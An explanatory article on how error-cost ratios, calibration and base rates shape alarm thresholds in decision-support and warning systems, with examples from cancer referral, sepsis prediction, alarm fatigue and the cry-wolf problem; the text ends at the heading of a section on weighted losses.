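# How the choice of objective pushes decision-support models toward worst-case readings of ambiguous evidence

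## Evidence, belief and action in a warning system

A decision-support model is a computer model that takes in evidence about a case and returns something a person can act on, such as a risk estimate, a warning or a recommendation. Hospitals use such models to decide who needs urgent care, and banks use them to detect fraudulent payments. The evidence is usually *ambiguous*, meaning that it fits both a threatening reading and a harmless one, as a headache or an odd login does.

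Designers set a model's objective through the quantity that training minimizes, the penalties they assign to its mistakes, and sometimes an explicit instruction to avoid threats. Any of these can push the model toward a *worst-case interpretation*, in which it judges ambiguous evidence to be more threatening than the probabilities support, or describes it or acts on it that way. An objective can also push the model toward too little alarm. Distinguishing either fault from sensible caution requires a few ideas from probability and decision theory.

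The simplest warning system can either raise the *alarm*, treating the case as a threat, or *hold*. Holding when the threat is real is a *miss*, and raising the alarm when there is no threat is a *false alarm*. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard account of such a choice, in which a belief about how likely the threat is combines with utilities, the values someone places on the outcomes, to give an action. The same risk can therefore justify different actions under different utilities.

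### From a sign to a probability

Suppose 10,000 cases pass through a warning system and 200 of them are real threats. The *base rate*, the share of cases that are real threats, is 2%. The system looks for a single sign, which appears in half of the real threats and a tenth of the harmless cases.

| | Real threat | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present (flagged) | 100 | 980 | 1,080 |
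| Sign absent | 100 | 8,820 | 8,920 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,080 flagged cases, 100 are real, so a flagged case is real with probability 100/1,080, or 9.3%. This is the *posterior probability*, the probability of a threat given the evidence. For a case without the sign, it is 100/8,920, or 1.1%. The sign is useful because it more than quadruples the probability of a threat from the initial 2%, but a flagged case is still almost ten times as likely to be harmless as real. The share of harmless cases that the system flags, 10%, is easily confused with the share of flagged cases that are harmless, 91%.

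Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that is easier to carry around. Odds compare the two possibilities directly, so a base rate of 2% is odds of 2:98. The *likelihood ratio* of the sign is how often it appears in real cases divided by how often it appears in harmless ones, here 50% over 10%, which is 5. The rule is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

and 2:98 times 5 is 10:98, or 10 chances in 108, which is 9.3% again. The table shows why this works. Before anyone looks for the sign there are 200 real cases against 9,800 harmless ones. Looking for it keeps half of the first group and a tenth of the second, so the ratio between them grows by a factor of five.

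The odds form separates the effect of the sign from the effect of the base rate. Where 20% of cases are real, a sign with a likelihood ratio of 5 raises the odds from 20:80 to 100:80, which is a posterior of 56%. With the same likelihood ratio, the posterior is 0.5% where one case in 1,000 is real.

### From a probability to an action

A *loss* is a number for how bad an outcome is. When the probabilities are known, the usual rule is to take the action with the smallest *expected loss*, the average loss weighted by how likely each outcome is. Count a false alarm as a loss of one unit. Raising the alarm on all 1,080 flagged cases produces 980 false alarms, a loss of 980 units, while holding on all of them produces 100 misses. If a miss counts as 20 units, holding loses 2,000 units, so raising the alarm is better even though more than nine in ten alarms are false. If a miss counts as only 2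 units, holding loses 200 units and is much better. The *cost ratio*, the loss from a miss divided by the loss from a false alarm, determines the *threshold*, the probability at or above which the system raises the alarm, and a higher ratio means a lower threshold.

In machine learning, "loss" also means *training loss*, the quantity that a training procedure reduces as it compares a model's outputs with the right answers. Training loss may differ from the losses a user would suffer, and a designer who builds those losses into it may change the model's probabilities as well as the actions it recommends.

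### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the cases it puts at 10% should prove real. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks real threats above harmless cases, regardless of the probabilities it assigns. A model can have either property without the other. For example, a model that gives every case in the warning system above a 2% risk is calibrated but useless for choosing between cases.

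The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which radar engineers developed during the Second World War, is the usual way to show discrimination. It plots the share of real threats that set off the alarm on the vertical axis against the share of harmless cases that do on the horizontal axis. Each threshold gives one point, and lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right. In the warning system, raising the alarm only on cases with the sign gives a point at 10% on the horizontal axis and 50% on the vertical. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen real threat ranks above a randomly chosen harmless case, with ties counted as half. A coin flip has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. In this system, the real threat has the sign and the harmless case lacks it in 45% of such pairs, and the two tie in another 50%, so the AUC is 0.45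 + 0.25 = 0.70.

Now suppose the model gives every flagged case a probability of 60% and every other case 10%. The ranking is unchanged and the AUC is still 0.70, but only 9.3% of the cases given 60% are real. This is *inflated risk*, a stated probability higher than the rate at which such cases are real. A user with a threshold of 5%, who used to get alarms on the 1,080 flagged cases, now gets them on all 10,000 cases.

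*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. A validation study in 2 million patients found almost equal AUCs, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 and NICE Framingham 206. NICE Framingham, which ranked patients marginally better, would thus lead doctors to treat nearly twice as many men. A model that underestimates risk would instead leave people untreated.

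The harm from an inflated probability depends on whether someone adjusts the threshold to match. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) bases a test on this, with one version that keeps the threshold chosen for the model before further training and another that re-tunes it on held-out cases. If training raises the scores without changing their order, performance drops under the old threshold but not under the new one. In the example above, any threshold between 10% and 60% would bring the alarms back to the original 1,080 cases, but anyone who read the 60% as a probability would still overestimate the risk.

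Human readers vary in similar ways. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* compares six examiners who judged scans of a salivary gland. One was best at telling malignant cases from the rest. Two others were worse at this and also more inclined to call a scan malignant. A reader may raise many false alarms because they are poor at telling cases apart, quick to raise the alarm, or both, and the number of false alarms alone doesn't show which.

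### Three responses to 9.3%

When a case is flagged, a system can raise the alarm because missing a real threat would be harmful. It can also estimate the risk as far higher than 9.3%, or tell the user that the threat is likely. These responses can all look like caution from outside, but they need different justifications.

When one kind of error is worse than the other, a warning can be justified without any distorted belief. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, give the example of a gamble that pays 10,000 dollars with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses one dollar. Someone who accepts it will usually lose the dollar, but accepting is still right and requires no false belief. Similarly, a walker who steps around a long dark object on a forest path need not think it is a snake. She only needs to know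 that mistaking a snake for a stick is worse than the reverse. In the paper's formal model, unequal error costs lower the strength of belief a person needs before acting, while bias in how people perceive evidence is a separate mechanism with its own parameters. In the paper's behavioural experiment, unequal costs shifted choices, but a prompt meant to trigger a bias toward seeing hidden agents had no detectable effect. One experiment with one prompt does not rule out such biases, but it does suggest that frequent false alarms are weak evidence of distorted belief.

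The harm of a miss, however great, does not justify a higher probability estimate. A system that gives the flagged cases a 60% probability of being real threats predicts 648 threats among them, but there are only 100. The inflated estimate also misleads users with different priorities. A user who considers a miss only twice as bad as a false alarm should not raise the alarm at the true probability of 9.3%, and the loss from holding back is 200 units over the flagged cases. Told 60%, the same user raises the alarm, and the loss is 980 units. Even users who care greatly about misses are misled, because they apply their own weighting to an estimate that already includes one and so count the harm of a miss twice.

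A system can also estimate the probability correctly and choose the right action, yet still write "this is likely a threat". The best argument for doing so is that users ignore low numbers, so exaggerating gets them to do what is in their interest. Besides the costs of the errors, this argument needs a claim about how users respond to low numbers and a claim that misleading them is acceptable. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* that two clinicians may agree on the probability of an emergency and recommend different actions because they weigh the two errors differently, and that no weighting is universally correct. Exaggeration takes this value judgement away from users, because someone who is told "likely" when the figure is 9.3% can't weigh the errors using the actual probability.

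### The doctor who orders a scan

A doctor can send a patient for an urgent scan and say, "this is probably nothing," without contradicting herself. The scan can be worthwhile and the reassurance true, because acting on a possibility is different from believing it.

British practice shows that a doctor can be right both to refer someone urgently for suspected cancer and to believe that the person probably does not have it. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines, bases its advice on urgent cancer referrals and urgent investigations such as brain scans on a posterior probability of 3%, meaning a 3% chance that a person with those symptoms has cancer. Few recommendations in the previous guideline had corresponded to a risk below 5%. The group that revised it wanted to find more cancers, and chose 3% after weighing the financial cost and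 clinical drawbacks of referring and testing more people. It used a lower threshold for children, without fixing a number, and did not apply the 3% threshold to routine tests such as chest X-rays. NICE's *Suspected cancer* guideline also advises doctors to tell people that they are being referred to a cancer service and to reassure them, as appropriate, that most people referred will not have cancer. This reassurance is accurate, since around 6% of urgent suspected cancer referrals lead to a cancer diagnosis, according to Cancer Research UK's *Variation in performance on the Faster Diagnosis Pathway* (2025).

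So the doctor acts on a low probability, believes it is low and says so. Two colleagues could order the same scan and still make a mistake. One writes "50% risk of cancer" in the notes, and a surgeon who relies on them may operate too readily. The other puts the risk at 6% but tells the patient that cancer is likely, to make sure he attends. A reassured patient may indeed stay at home, but the doctor can address this by giving the reason for the scan along with the probability. A third doctor could make the opposite mistake by thinking "this is probably nothing" and sending the patient home on that ground alone. This doctor has the right belief but hasn't considered the harm a missed cancer could do.

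The simple warning system has two options, but medicine often has a third: a test, such as a scan, that is a milder step than treatment. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, tests between the two, and treats without further testing above the upper one. Belief and action remain separate with this third option, because the test's risks and reliability affect the thresholds but not the probability of disease, which depends on the evidence.

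### Finding the belief behind a model's action

A language model is trained to produce text, so it is less obvious that it has beliefs than that a doctor does. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treated this as a question about prediction. They gave each model 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, a game of hidden roles, and forecasts of social science experiments. Some requests asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, could predict the rest. For highly capable models it could, ranking the held-out answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models did much worse. The probability that a capable model stated when asked was also a fairly good measure of the inferred number. It is therefore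 reasonable to use "belief" as shorthand for a capable model's estimate, but riskier to do so for a weak model's.

Separating belief from action makes it possible to ask which part of a decision went wrong. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that OpenAI's consumer health tool gave insufficiently urgent advice in 52% of emergencies. The tool might have failed to recognise the emergencies, or it might have recognised them but set its threshold for urgent advice too high. In their triage study, Yamin and colleagues gave the same cases to several models, including the one that reportedly underlay the tool, and asked in separate queries for the probability of an emergency and for a recommendation. The models ranked the cases very well, with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99 on the clear-cut ones, so the researchers attributed most of the problem to how the tool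 implicitly weighed missed emergencies against false alarms. The threshold does not explain everything, because even allowing for its false-alarm rate, the tool caught fewer emergencies than the underlying model's probabilities should have allowed. The researchers could not rerun the tool because that version was no longer available.

### When the probability is itself unknown

A probability can be known even when the evidence in each case is ambiguous. Every flagged case in the warning system fits both readings, but the 9.3% figure is still firm because the counts behind it are known. In other situations, the evidence supports only a range of probabilities. The economist Frank Knight made this distinction in 1921, separating measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. Daniel Ellsberg illustrated it in a 1961 thought experiment with two urns of 100 balls, one holding 50 red and 50 black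 and the other an unknown mixture of the two colors. People tend to prefer betting on the first urn.

Suppose the warning system moves to a new site where nobody has counted the threats, and the base rate is known only to lie between 0.5% and 5%. The sign still has a likelihood ratio of 5, so the posterior lies between 2.5% and 21%. A user with a threshold of 1% should raise the alarm at either end of that range, and a user with a threshold of 30% should hold at either end. A threshold of 5% falls inside the range, so it doesn't determine whether to raise the alarm, and the user needs a further rule for unknown probabilities. Under the most cautious rules, the user plans for the worst end of the range.

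"As high as 21%" can easily become "21%" here. Acting as though the risk were 21% may be a defensible policy, but reporting 21% as the estimate hides the fact that the evidence also allows 2.5%. Reporting 2.5% is equally misleading because it hides the possibility of a higher risk. Counting past cases at the new site would narrow the range. At the old site, more counting would barely change the 9.3%, and distinguishing the 100 real cases from the 980 harmless ones would require a better sign.

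## Unequal error costs: when an alarm that is probably false is still right

For the cases the warning system flags, a user who considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms should raise the alarm, but a user who considers it only as bad as 2 should not. The two actions are equally good at some ratio between 2 and 20, which can be calculated with simple algebra.

### The threshold

Write p for the probability that a case is a real threat, c_FP for the cost of a false alarm (a "false positive") and c_FN for the cost of a miss (a "false negative"). Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Raising the alarm is a mistake only if the case is harmless, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × c_FP. Holding is a mistake only if the threat is real, so its expected loss is p × c_FN. The alarm is at least as good as holding when

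(1 − p) × c_FP ≤ p × c_FN

and collecting the terms in p gives

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The threshold for raising the alarm is 1/(1 + R), where R is the cost of a missed threat divided by the cost of a false alarm. Doubling both costs therefore leaves the threshold unchanged. The rule "raise the alarm if a threat is more likely than not" minimizes expected loss only when the two costs are equal, which makes the threshold 50%.

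| Cost ratio | Threshold | Loss from alarms on all 1,080 flagged cases | Loss from holding on them | Better action at 9.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 980 | 100 | Hold |
| 5 | 16.7% | 980 | 500 | Hold |
| 10 | 9.1% | 980 | 1,000 | Alarm |
| 100 | 1.0% | 980 | 10,000 | Alarm |

At a cost ratio of 10, the flagged cases just clear the threshold and the alarm is right, even though about 91 in 100 of these alarms are false. At a ratio of 5, they fall well short. The alarm becomes right above a ratio of 9.8, the number of harmless flagged cases for each real one. At a ratio of 100, even the cases without the sign justify an alarm, though only 1.1% of them are real, so the user would do best to raise it on all 10,000 cases.

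Combined with Bayes' rule, the threshold implies that the alarm is right when the likelihood ratio of the evidence is at least the prior odds against a threat divided by the cost ratio. In the warning system those odds are 98:2, or 49, so with a cost ratio of 10 the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of at least 4.9. The sign's likelihood ratio is 5, which is just enough to justify the alarm. If only one case in 1,000 were real, the same sign would justify an alarm only for someone who thought a miss was at least about 200 times as bad as a false alarm.

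The same calculation applies in computer security. In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) treat a missed attack as ten times as bad as a wasted investigation, which gives the same 9.1% probability threshold for passing an alert to further investigation.

### Costs that make sense together

Correct decisions can have costs too, so a full description of a decision needs a *cost matrix*, with one entry for each combination of action and true state. The net loss from an error is the difference between the entries for the wrong and right actions in the same state. Babii, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Binary Choice with Asymmetric Loss in a Data-Rich Environment*, give the general threshold as the net loss from a false alarm divided by the sum of the net losses from a false alarm and a miss. The cost ratio is then the net loss from a miss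 divided by the net loss from a false alarm.

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives two conditions for a reasonable cost matrix: a false alarm must cost more than correctly holding, and a miss must cost more than correctly raising the alarm. An organization can break one of these conditions without noticing. Suppose a manager penalizes staff for every miss and never for a false alarm. A false alarm then costs the staff no more than holding, so they can do no better than to raise the alarm every time, whatever the evidence. If the manager penalizes only false alarms, the staff should always hold. Elkan generalizes this to any number of actions: if one action costs at least as much as another in every possible state, there is never a reason to choose it. A designer who scores a model only on the threats it misses creates the same problem, and improving the model's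 probability estimates will not fix it.

Costs can also satisfy both conditions and still be wrong. Elkan's example is the matrix that came with a dataset of German loan applicants. It assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a customer who would have repaid, 5 to approving one who defaults, and 0 to both correct decisions. But refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The matrix mixes baselines by counting a forgone profit as a cost without counting the same profit as a gain when the bank earns it. Elkan shows the error with two groups of four customers. The first has one customer for each entry in the matrix, and the bank ends up 4 units poorer. In the second, all four customers receive loans and repay them, and the bank ends up 4 units richer. The groups' total costs should therefore differ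 by 8, but the matrix gives totals of 6 and 0.

This error makes the cost totals wrong but doesn't change which loans the bank should approve. In a consistent matrix, refusal costs 0, a repaid loan costs −1 and a default costs 5. Wrongly refusing is still 1 unit worse than approving, and wrongly approving is 5 units worse than refusing, so the threshold for refusal is a default probability of one in six under either matrix. However, the bank can't use the faulty matrix to compare total costs across different groups of customers. If it tried to fix the matrix by adding the profit on good loans but kept the charge for refusing good customers, it would count that profit twice. Its threshold would rise to two in seven, or 28.6%, and it would approve loans that it should refuse.

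The right threshold may also differ from case to case. In Elkan's card-payment example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in customer annoyance, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the chance of fraud is at least 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is at least 3.8%. If the chance of fraud is 9.3%, the bank should approve the smaller payment and refuse the larger. An outsider who saw the bank refuse more large payments might conclude that its model rated them as more likely to be fraudulent, when the difference came only from the amount at stake.

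### The smoke detector argument

In evolutionary medicine, Randolph Nesse calls a version of this threshold the *smoke detector principle*. He uses it to explain why panic, pain, vomiting and other bodily defenses are so often triggered when nothing is wrong. The idea has spread well beyond medicine as a general defense of frequent false alarms, so its assumptions need examining.

An alarm that is probably false can still be right when missing a threat does much more harm than responding to a false alarm. Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* gives the example of an animal that uses 300 kilocalories to flee but loses 300,000 on average if it fails to flee an attack. If fleeing protects it completely, the animal should flee whenever the probability of a predator is above one in 1,000. At that threshold, 999 out of 1,000 flights will be from nothing. If fleeing only halves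 the damage from an attack, the animal should weigh the energy it uses against the half it avoids.

The argument's remaining premise is that the evidence is noisy. If lions always sounded different from mice, there would be no false alarms, however much worse it is to miss a lion than to run from a mouse. False alarms happen because lions and mice sometimes sound alike, and a low threshold for running makes the listener run from most of these ambiguous sounds.

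The 999 in 1,000 figure applies to cues exactly at the threshold. Many cues are stronger, so the share of false alarms among all flights is lower. To calculate that share, Nesse keeps the cost ratio at 1,000 and supposes that the average danger cue is two standard deviations stronger than the average harmless one. If danger causes half of all cues, half of all responses are false alarms. If it causes a tenth of them, 89% are. Doubling the separation between the two kinds of cue, which would be a huge improvement in any detector, still leaves 65%. Under these assumptions, a well-designed system would produce mostly false alarms, although producing them doesn't show that a system is well designed.

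Nesse (2018), *The smoke detector principle*, assumes that a response such as running costs the same whether or not the danger is there. The threshold is then the cost of responding divided by the cost of the unprotected harm. This assumption makes almost no difference at 1,000 to 1, but it matters when the ratio is modest, and in the warning system it reverses the decision. If an alarm costs one unit even when the threat is real, and a miss costs 10, the threshold is 10% and the flagged cases, at 9.3%, fall below it.

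Like the walker who steps around a possible snake, the animal need not think that the danger is likely.

### When false alarms are not cheap

The premise most open to doubt is that false alarms impose little burden. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse draws his conclusion about defenses that meet this condition, and he gives an example where small burdens may add up to more than the protection is worth. Many towns forbid parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance that a fire engine will need a given hydrant on a given day is below one in 100,000. He suspects that towns would be safer if they put parking meters there and gave the revenue to the fire department.

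False alarms also do less visible harm by weakening the response to later alarms. People who hear many of them may respond more slowly or stop responding, which is called *alarm fatigue* or the cry-wolf effect. Real smoke detectors are an example. After a large rollout in informal settlements in Cape Town, nuisance alarms became more common over time, according to *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements*. Cooking, steam and cigarettes set the devices off, especially in small homes with no wall between the stove and the bed. Residents gradually got used to the noise, and many households took the alarms down, so the low threshold left those households with no protection.

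Cazares (2017), in *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, collects cases in which operators silenced their equipment. In 1987, someone on an American warship off Bahrain had turned off an audible radar alarm because its frequent beeps bothered him, and the operator was looking away when the system flashed a warning of an Iraqi jet. The attack killed 37 sailors. After a train crash near Baltimore killed 15 people the same year, investigators found tape wrapped around a warning whistle in the cab. At Los Angeles airport in 2006, controllers switched off an aural alert after a false alarm, and two days later two aircraft narrowly missed each other. These cases show that operators do silence alarms and that disaster can follow, but they don't include a count of the silenced alarms that did no harm. In both 1987 cases, the reported complaint was about the noise, so a quieter alarm might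 have helped as much as a more accurate one.

Low base rates make frequent false alarms hard to avoid. Cazares's imaginary cargo scanner catches 90 of 100 bombs and wrongly flags only 500 of 10,000 harmless items. Those rates look good to its developer, but only 15% of the 590 alarms its operator must handle are real.

Most of the numbers on alarm fatigue come from hospitals. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that, in one body of research, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction warnings, with a median of 87%. The review also describes a medical center where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of which were later judged clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with a quarter as many alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*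 reports override rates above 90% for medication alerts and warns that overriding can become a habit, leading doctors to dismiss true alerts along with false ones.

High override rates are weaker evidence of alarm fatigue than they seem. A user who checked every flagged case and dismissed exactly the harmless ones would still override 91% of the warning system's alarms. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* similarly notes that an override may reflect a duplicate message or a sound clinical decision rather than fatigue. To show fatigue, a study has to find that people dismiss real threats more often as they receive more alarms.

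*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. The negative effects included staff ignoring alarms that might have signalled a patient's decline. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a British study in which nurses who got more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who got fewer than 10. The study covered a single point in time and relied partly on nurses' own reports, and busy wards may produce both more alerts and more tired nurses.

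The remedy for alert fatigue depends on its cause. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two mechanisms: overload, in which people have too much work to sort useful alerts from useless ones, and desensitization, in which they stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Lighter workloads would help with overload even if the alerts stayed the same, while desensitization calls for repeating alerts less often.

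Mackie (2023) reports in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* that a single false public warning does not usually reduce the response to the next one if people understand why it happened, and that explanations can make even repeated false alarms more tolerable. Over time, though, people become less likely to act on warnings about hazards with a high share of false alarms. In Carnation, a town in Washington State where a siren repeatedly went off by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that she would still feel panic but would now wait to find out whether the alarm was real.

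### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital records software, released a commercial model that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model, and it has had unusually thorough outside testing. Early treatment of sepsis saves lives, so missing a case is very harmful and a low alarm threshold looks sensible.

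*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* restates the results of a validation published in 2021, which found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients at standard alert settings and that 12% of its alerts were right. The model was not good enough at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, and moving the alert threshold could have reduced either missed cases or false alarms only by increasing the other.

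Doctors were already treating many of the patients the model caught. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the model identified 183 patients who had not received timely antibiotics, out of 2,552 with sepsis. It caught about 840 of the 2,552, so only around one in five of its correct alarms gave staff a warning they clearly needed. This matters for the premise that responding to an alarm prevents harm, because an alarm about a patient already on antibiotics prevents very little.

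Epic disputed the findings. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said the company's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition of sepsis onset, based on billing codes, that he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. To compare sites fairly, they set each threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases. At that setting, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old model. Better discrimination roughly halved the number of false alarms per true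 alarm without adding missed cases. The published rates imply that the model flags about 5% to 19% of all visits, depending on the site.

Whether these alarms are worth raising depends on what counts as one alarm. Per patient, there are between three and seven false alarms for each true one, so the alarms as a group are worthwhile if a missed case is at least seven times as bad as a wasted check. But the model rescores every patient every 15 minutes. Counting each score above the threshold as an alert, Wong and colleagues found that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case that developed within 12 hours. By that count, a missed case would have to be 20 to 34 times as bad as a wasted check for the alerts to be worthwhile. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar gap, with 14.5% of flagged patients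 but only about 4% of individual alerts proving right. The per-patient ratio applies if a hospital adds each flagged patient to a watchlist once, and the per-alert ratio applies if it calls a nurse each time. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced their number in Wong and colleagues' simulation, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

None of this evidence measures alert fatigue directly. Wong and colleagues did not set out to test whether the alerts changed patients' outcomes, and the Tufts preprint only predicts that staff could not sustain 24 false alerts for each true one.

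### How lost trust moves the threshold

The threshold formula can account for alarm fatigue through a higher false-alarm cost, which should include the harm a false alarm does to later responses. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a simulation of flood warnings, calls this harm an "implicit cost" and finds that forecasters should limit false alarms even when a needless evacuation costs nothing in itself.

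In the warning system, a small implicit cost per false alarm can make holding the better policy. At a cost ratio of 10, raising the alarm on the flagged cases beats holding by a total of 20 units and produces 980 false alarms. Holding therefore becomes better if each false alarm does more than about 0.02 units of damage to later responses. At a cost ratio of 20, that threshold rises to a little over one unit per false alarm.

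Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, use the fable to calculate how far the threshold should move. A false alarm costs $60, because six villagers each lose an hour worth $10, and a missed wolf costs $600, because three sheep worth $200 each are lost. The boy should therefore cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, which means up to 90% of his alarms could be false. The villagers in the story stopped responding after two or three false alarms, so by this calculation they may be as much at fault as the boy.

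Suppose that only some fraction of people act on a warning. If that fraction is fixed, the best threshold stays where it was, because ignoring warnings shrinks their costs and their benefits alike. The threshold moves when the fraction depends on the threshold itself. In the simplest version of the model, every forecast probability from 0 to 1 is equally common, acting costs almost nothing, and the share of people who comply equals the threshold t. Warnings then come before a share 1 − t² of all losses, so the share of losses that people prevent is

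t × (1 − t²).

With a threshold of 1%, warnings come before almost every loss, but only one person in 100 acts on them, so about 1% of the losses are prevented. The share prevented is largest, at 38%, when t = 1/√3, or 58%. Warnings then come before two-thirds of the losses, and 58% of people act. The standard analysis would have put the threshold close to zero. Roulston and Smith note that Britain's weather service used a threshold of 60% for early warnings of severe weather, which looks far too high unless one accounts for people who ignore warnings.

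That version assumes a very distrustful public. With milder distrust and a cost of acting equal to 1% of the loss, the best threshold is about 30%. On the model's assumptions, using it in place of 1% cuts expected costs by more than half and raises compliance from about 40% to 79%. The saving is under 5%, though, where people respond only to near-certain warnings and near-certain forecasts are rare. Roulston and Smith chose the curve linking false alarms to compliance for convenience, and they call the real relationship poorly understood. The model is therefore good evidence that the threshold should rise, but much weaker evidence for any particular figure.

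Compliance also depends on the detector's accuracy. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019) presents a game-theoretic model of workplace evacuations in which full compliance is achievable when the detector is accurate enough, but not when it is poor. The cry-wolf effect appears at intermediate accuracy, where the authority sometimes orders an evacuation even though its detector shows no threat. These results come from illustrative numbers, not observed evacuations.

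Raising the threshold has its own drawback, since it withholds warnings from people who would have acted on them. Having the first alarm trigger only a second check avoids some of this. Cazares sends the cargo scanner's 590 alarms to a slower and more expensive second scanner, which clears all but 108. Of those, 88 are real, so the share of true alarms rises from 15% to 81%, but the second scanner misses two bombs that the first had caught.

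Analysts may also misuse the scores they see. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated security analysts who acted only on raw scores of 70% or more. These simulated analysts missed more attacks and ran up far larger losses than a policy using calibrated probabilities and the 9.1% threshold. But Chowdhury and Tanvir assumed the 70% rule and tested no human analysts, and their costs leave out fatigue, the main reason real analysts might ignore low scores. Their design also forwards any alert with a probability between 45% and 55% as a safety measure, which adds nothing because those alerts already exceed the 9.1% threshold.

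### Who sets the ratio, and who pays

In Nesse's examples, the same animal uses energy running from false alarms and suffers the attack if it fails to run from a real one, so natural selection balances the two harms. Few designed warning systems work this way. With the sepsis model, nurses deal with the false alarms and patients suffer from the misses, while the person who sets the threshold may be neither a nurse nor a patient. The 60% setting corresponded to scores ranging from 14 to 37 at the four health systems, so a hospital that copied another's threshold would get a different balance of errors without choosing it.

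People who are harmed by only one kind of error tend to set the ratio to suit themselves. Nesse's example is doctors who order more tests than are good for a patient because a missed diagnosis could bring a lawsuit. The threshold may be right given what the doctor stands to lose, but the patient has to go through the extra needles, scans and worry.

No dataset contains the correct ratio of error costs. Babii and colleagues stress that the decision-maker usually supplies the costs, from a judgement about social welfare or a cost-benefit analysis, rather than estimating them from the outcomes. In an earlier version of the cargo article, Cazares (2015) asks for a frank assessment of each error's costs, including those that aren't monetary. For airport screening, Scurich, John and Burns, in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, call the acceptable trade-off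 "an inherently subjective value judgment" and warn that officials already make it implicitly, in ways that some of the people affected may not accept.

Officials can fix one error rate instead of stating how much worse one error is than the other, but some people still bear the other error. Scurich and colleagues consider a moderately informative risk score for deciding which passengers may use a faster security lane. If the authority lets through 10% of the passengers who should not be in that lane, about 60% of low-risk passengers must queue for ordinary screening. Tightening the limit to 1% raises that share to about 90%. Anyone who thinks the stricter limit is worthwhile has implicitly weighed those passengers' time against the risk of letting the wrong people through.

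False alarms can also burden some groups more than others. Babii and colleagues apply their method to decisions about whom to jail before trial, where a false alarm means detaining someone who would not have reoffended. They cite ProPublica's reporting that COMPAS, a commercial risk score that judges used in Florida, wrongly classed black defendants as high risk disproportionately often. Their method lets a decision-maker weight errors differently for different groups. This makes the value judgement explicit, but the decision-maker still has to choose the weights.

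A yes-or-no warning has somebody's ratio of error costs built into it. Roulston and Smith add that it contains a guess about how many false alarms its users will tolerate, and that forecasters who publish probabilities don't have to make either assumption. Elkan likewise recommends, for two common kinds of learning method, estimating probabilities from the unaltered training data and applying the costs afterwards. He also shows, with a proof, how to build a chosen threshold into a model by changing the mix of examples it learns from.

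## How weighted losses and rebalanced data inflate the stated risk

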